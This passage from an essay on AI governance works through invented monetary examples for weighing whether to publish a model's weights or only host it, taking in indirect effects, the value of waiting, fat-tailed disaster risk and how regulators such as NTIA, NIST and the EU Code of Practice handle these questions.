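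Indirect effects can also favour release. Suppose the hosted service already suits most people, so that open weights bring ordinary users only £20 million. The direct effects are now a loss of £10 million (£50 million − £60 million). This time the volunteers run the model on their own computers to sort reports and draft patches, which saves the people who rely on their programs a total of £18 million. Outside researchers study the weights and learn to recognise AI-written attacks, which prevents £12 million of damage from other models. The rival doesn't respond, and the lost repairs are worth only £5 million because few defenders would have used the time. Subtracting the same £6 million for the lost option to withdraw leaves publishing worth £9 million more than hosting. An assessor who counted only direct effects would have wrongly kept the model private.

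### Counting the same harm twice

The table could count a break-in twice, as direct misuse and as a result of overload, if volunteers took too long to repair the flaw it used. To avoid this, the company has to calculate the £60 million for misuse as if volunteers worked at their usual speed, and include only the extra damage from delays in the £9 million. If it had based its misuse estimate on a period when volunteers were already overwhelmed, that estimate would already include damage from delays, so the company would need to drop the £9 million or recalculate the £60 million.

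Defensive spending creates a similar problem. If companies spend £10 million on a system that prevents £20 million of fraud, the cost of the threat is the £10 million plus any fraud the system fails to prevent. Adding the £20 million would count fraud that never happened as harm from the release.

Commey uses a separate term for irreversibility, which covers only lasting losses that the yearly misuse estimates leave out. The same rule works for W. In the worked case, W should include the newly discovered danger but not the ordinary break-ins the company already expected.

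### The value of waiting

Because a company can't recall published weights, waiting has a value of its own when the company expects to learn something.

Take a simpler invented case. Publishing is worth £30 million more than hosting if defenders can cope with the new attacks, which has a 70% chance, and £50 million less if they can't. Publishing today has an expected value of

(0.7 × £30 million) − (0.3 × £50 million) = £6 million.

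This is better than never publishing. But suppose the company could host the model for two months and find out whether defenders can cope. Since the rival's model arrives in six months, waiting would lose a third of the benefit, leaving £20 million. The company would then publish only if defenders could cope, so the expected value of waiting is 0.7 × £20 million, or £14 million, which is £8 million more than publishing today.

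If the company learned nothing in those two months, waiting would only shrink the expected gain from £6 million to £4 million. So a company that wants to wait for more evidence needs someone to be gathering it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, points out that the evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after developers have released the models. Two months of hosting would show what people do with a monitored model, but perhaps not what they would do with a copy whose safeguards they had removed.

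Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a hospital loses its records to an attack that the open-weight model would have helped it prevent, publishing the model later won't restore them. That harm belongs in the estimate of what defenders lose during the delay. When an assessor counts harm this way to compare publishing now, later or never, the comparison already includes the losses that the company can't undo, so the assessor shouldn't also subtract W.

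A company that decides to wait should know what would change its mind, and Commey recommends recording this in advance. Commey suggests reopening the decision if comparable foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply, users remove the safeguards, or promised protections are never put in place. Any of these could lead the company to tighten or loosen access to a hosted model, but once a model's weights are public, the company can do little more than warn people.

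### Rare disasters

Suppose publishing adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does £1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is £100 million, larger than any term in the worked case. If the chance is only 1 in a million, the expected loss is £1 million and hardly matters. The database of weapons plots discussed earlier includes no biological attack with a hundred or more casualties, so an assessor can't use it to judge which of these probabilities is closer to the truth for an attack that would kill a million people.

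The problem is worst when losses have a "fat tail", which means that very large losses are rare but still common enough to have a major effect on the average. In one standard model, the chance that an incident does more than x of damage is

(m / x)^a,

where m is the smallest possible loss and a measures how quickly larger losses become rare. The average loss is a × m / (a − 1) if a is greater than 1. If a is 1 or less, the average has no limit. The table shows what this means when m is £1 million.

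| a | Typical (median) loss | Average loss | Chance that an incident costs more than £1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £1.3 million | £1.5 million | 1 in a billion |
| 2 | £1.4 million | £2 million | 1 in a million |
| 1.1 | £1.9 million | £11 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | £2 million | No limit | 1 in 1,000 |

The typical incident is similar in every row. An assessor with records of only ten incidents might not be able to tell the second row from the third, even though the average loss is more than five times as high in the third. Real losses can't be infinite, but if a is close to 1, the average depends heavily on the worst disaster the assessor considers possible.

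*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) suggests that assessors may have to ask experts about rare and severe harms, though researchers have hardly studied the limits of this method for AI. It also warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

One way round this is to leave the disaster out of the total and work out how likely it would have to be to change the decision. In the version of the worked case with 80% displacement and the full indirect harm, publishing is worth £15 million. If the disaster would cost £10 billion, publishing is no longer worthwhile once it raises the chance of disaster by more than 0.15 percentage points, or about 1 in 670. Experts may find it easier to say whether the increase is above or below that threshold than to estimate it exactly.

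An assessor who looks for unlikely disasters should look equally hard for unlikely benefits. For example, open weights might help somebody find a flaw that would otherwise have let an attacker shut down a power grid.

### Who pays, and how far ahead to look

A positive total can hide large losses for some people. In the version that gains £15 million, ordinary users are £45 million better off, while victims of the added break-ins lose £20 million. The users could in principle compensate the victims, but nothing in the calculation requires them to. The total also leaves out the volunteers' extra work unless the assessor puts a price on their time.

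The company's preferences are a poor guide to the total. Commey explains that a company may restrict a model too much because it earns subscription income and loses nothing when small defenders lack access. It may also release a model too freely because open weights attract developers to its products, while the harm from misuse falls on others. An assessor should therefore report who gains and who loses as well as the total.

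The answer also depends on how far ahead the assessor looks. In the original case, an assessor looking six months ahead would miss both the lost repairs and the rival's earlier release, and V would rise from −£25 million to zero. An assessor looking five years ahead would count four and a half years of lost repairs instead of 18 months, and V would fall to −£55 million. The longer horizon isn't necessarily better, because companies may replace much of the repaired software within five years.

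Discounting, which gives less weight to later effects, also makes a large difference. At the illustrative rate of 35% a year in Commey's model, a £10 million loss in five years counts as about £1.7 million today, compared with about £8.6 million at 3% a year. A high rate may be sensible for estimates that soon go out of date, but it is much harder to defend for deaths, since a person killed in five years loses about as much as a person killed tomorrow.

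### Are indirect effects too uncertain to count?

A critic could object that the worked case shows the danger of counting indirect effects. One set of invented effects turned a £15 million gain into a loss, and another turned a £10 million loss into a gain. Assessors can always imagine effects that support the decision they want, such as benefits to researchers if a company wants to publish, or a rival's panic if an official wants to restrict. On this view, they should count only the effects they can measure.

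But leaving an effect out of the sum is the same as setting it to zero, which is often a poor estimate. Nobody could have predicted how many hours Stenberg would lose to the flood of reports at curl, but a rough guess would probably have been more accurate than zero. A rule against uncertain inputs would also exclude direct misuse, because the displacement rate is unknown before a release.

Zero can be the right estimate of an indirect effect when the assessor has a reason for it. For example, if a release is as likely to delay a rival's next model by three months as to speed it up by three months, and both changes would matter equally, the expected effect is zero.

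Motivated guesses are still a worry, but an assessor can reduce it by adopting some rules before seeing the total. For each indirect effect, the assessor should name the people who would respond, explain why, and look for a past case in which similar people did. Long chains of events deserve little weight. If an effect requires four steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has only about a 6% chance.

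If plausible changes to the inputs would still change the decision, the calculation hasn't settled it, but it can show what to find out next. In the worked case, moving the displacement rate from 40% to 80% changes V by £40 million, more than the total indirect harm, so the company would learn most by studying where its blocked users go.

### Fixed limits and precaution

Cost-benefit analysis allows a large enough benefit to justify any risk, but many safety rules don't. Ziosi and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator sets a limit on how often catastrophic accidents may happen, and companies can't choose their own limit. Another common approach sorts risks into three bands: those that no benefit can justify, those that a company must reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept.

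Suppose a government forbids any release that adds more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of the £10 billion disaster. If the version worth £15 million adds a 1 in 800 chance, the expected cost of the disaster is £12.5 million. Publishing is still worth £2.5 million on average, but the limit forbids it. If the original version adds a 1 in 2,000 chance, the limit allows publishing it, even though that would lose £30 million on average. A limit can therefore rule out an option but can't show which of the remaining options is best, so an assessor can apply the limit first and then compare the options that remain.

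A limit on probability still requires someone to estimate the probability. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) advised the American standards agency NIST against deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing risk estimates with such limits. It suggested that thresholds could also refer to a model's capabilities and safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models, shows how this could work. One of its thresholds is reached when a model succeeds half the time at cyberattack tasks that take a typical expert eight hours. The developer would then have to check who outsiders were before giving them access to such capabilities, which in effect rules out open weights.

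Capability limits are easier to test, but they leave out most indirect effects. Commey points out that two equally capable models can need different release policies if attackers have different alternatives or defenders act at different speeds.

Precaution means acting against a serious threat before the evidence is complete. It is useful for disasters that produce no evidence until it is too late to prevent them, but it is a clear guide only when one option is plainly safer. Withholding a model that could guide someone through making a virus is probably the cautious choice, because a defence might take years to develop. Withholding a model that finds software flaws is less obviously cautious, because it leaves flaws unrepaired.

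Different kinds of harm are hard to combine under any of the three approaches. Ziosi and colleagues find no settled way to add up financial losses, deaths, rights violations and a decline in trust. They describe a principle from other industries under which a company may accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A developer might apply this by paying for repairs to offset the burden on overloaded volunteers. The principle would be much harder to apply to a decision that raised the risk of an epidemic but lowered the risk of fraud.

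### How official bodies treat these effects

In its 2024 report, NTIA counted a risk or benefit of open weights only if it was greater than for closed models, greater than for other technologies such as search engines, and additional to what already-released weights made possible. Under the last condition, each release can raise the baseline for judging the next. But NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute one more.

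NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect evidence, be ready to respond, and keep the option of restricting some models later. Waiting for evidence is sensible, but the government permanently loses that option for any model a developer publishes in the meantime. NTIA acknowledged that its report offered relatively little insight into future releases.

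In the second draft of its guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US agency NIST also emphasised marginal risk throughout and added material on how to apply the guidelines to open models in proportion to their risk.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is closer to a system of fixed limits. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in words or numbers, and define measurable tiers of risk. They may release a model only if they judge each risk and the overall risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors and for safeguards that fail. They don't have to estimate the benefits of release. Each signatory also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different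 decisions about the same model. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave the safety margin out of their policies and usually judge risks one at a time.

The Code covers indirect effects more clearly than NTIA's three conditions do. Under its appendices, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories are to consider whether a risk could set off others, whether it would be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate harm. The appendices also list the release strategy and the offence-defence balance as possible sources of risk. Signatories recognise that precaution has a role when the data don't allow a complete assessment. But the Code defines systemic risk narrowly, which may still exclude harms such as the overload at curl.

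The Code also limits how companies can use comparisons with other models. A signatory can skip some of the required work if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", but it must know the reference model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable, so it couldn't use a rival's dangerous model as the reference. Substitution counts for more in the rules on security. Under the Code, a company need not protect its model's weights if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

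American policy in 2026 has paid more attention to closed models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro in April. But Park (2026) reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that the voluntary testing framework the White House presented to companies on 4 August left open-weight models out of its security review. Developers of leading closed models were to give the government 30 days' early access for cybersecurity tests. If Park's account is right, the framework omits the releases where early testing is most valuable, because a developer can't withdraw released weights if a later test finds a problem.
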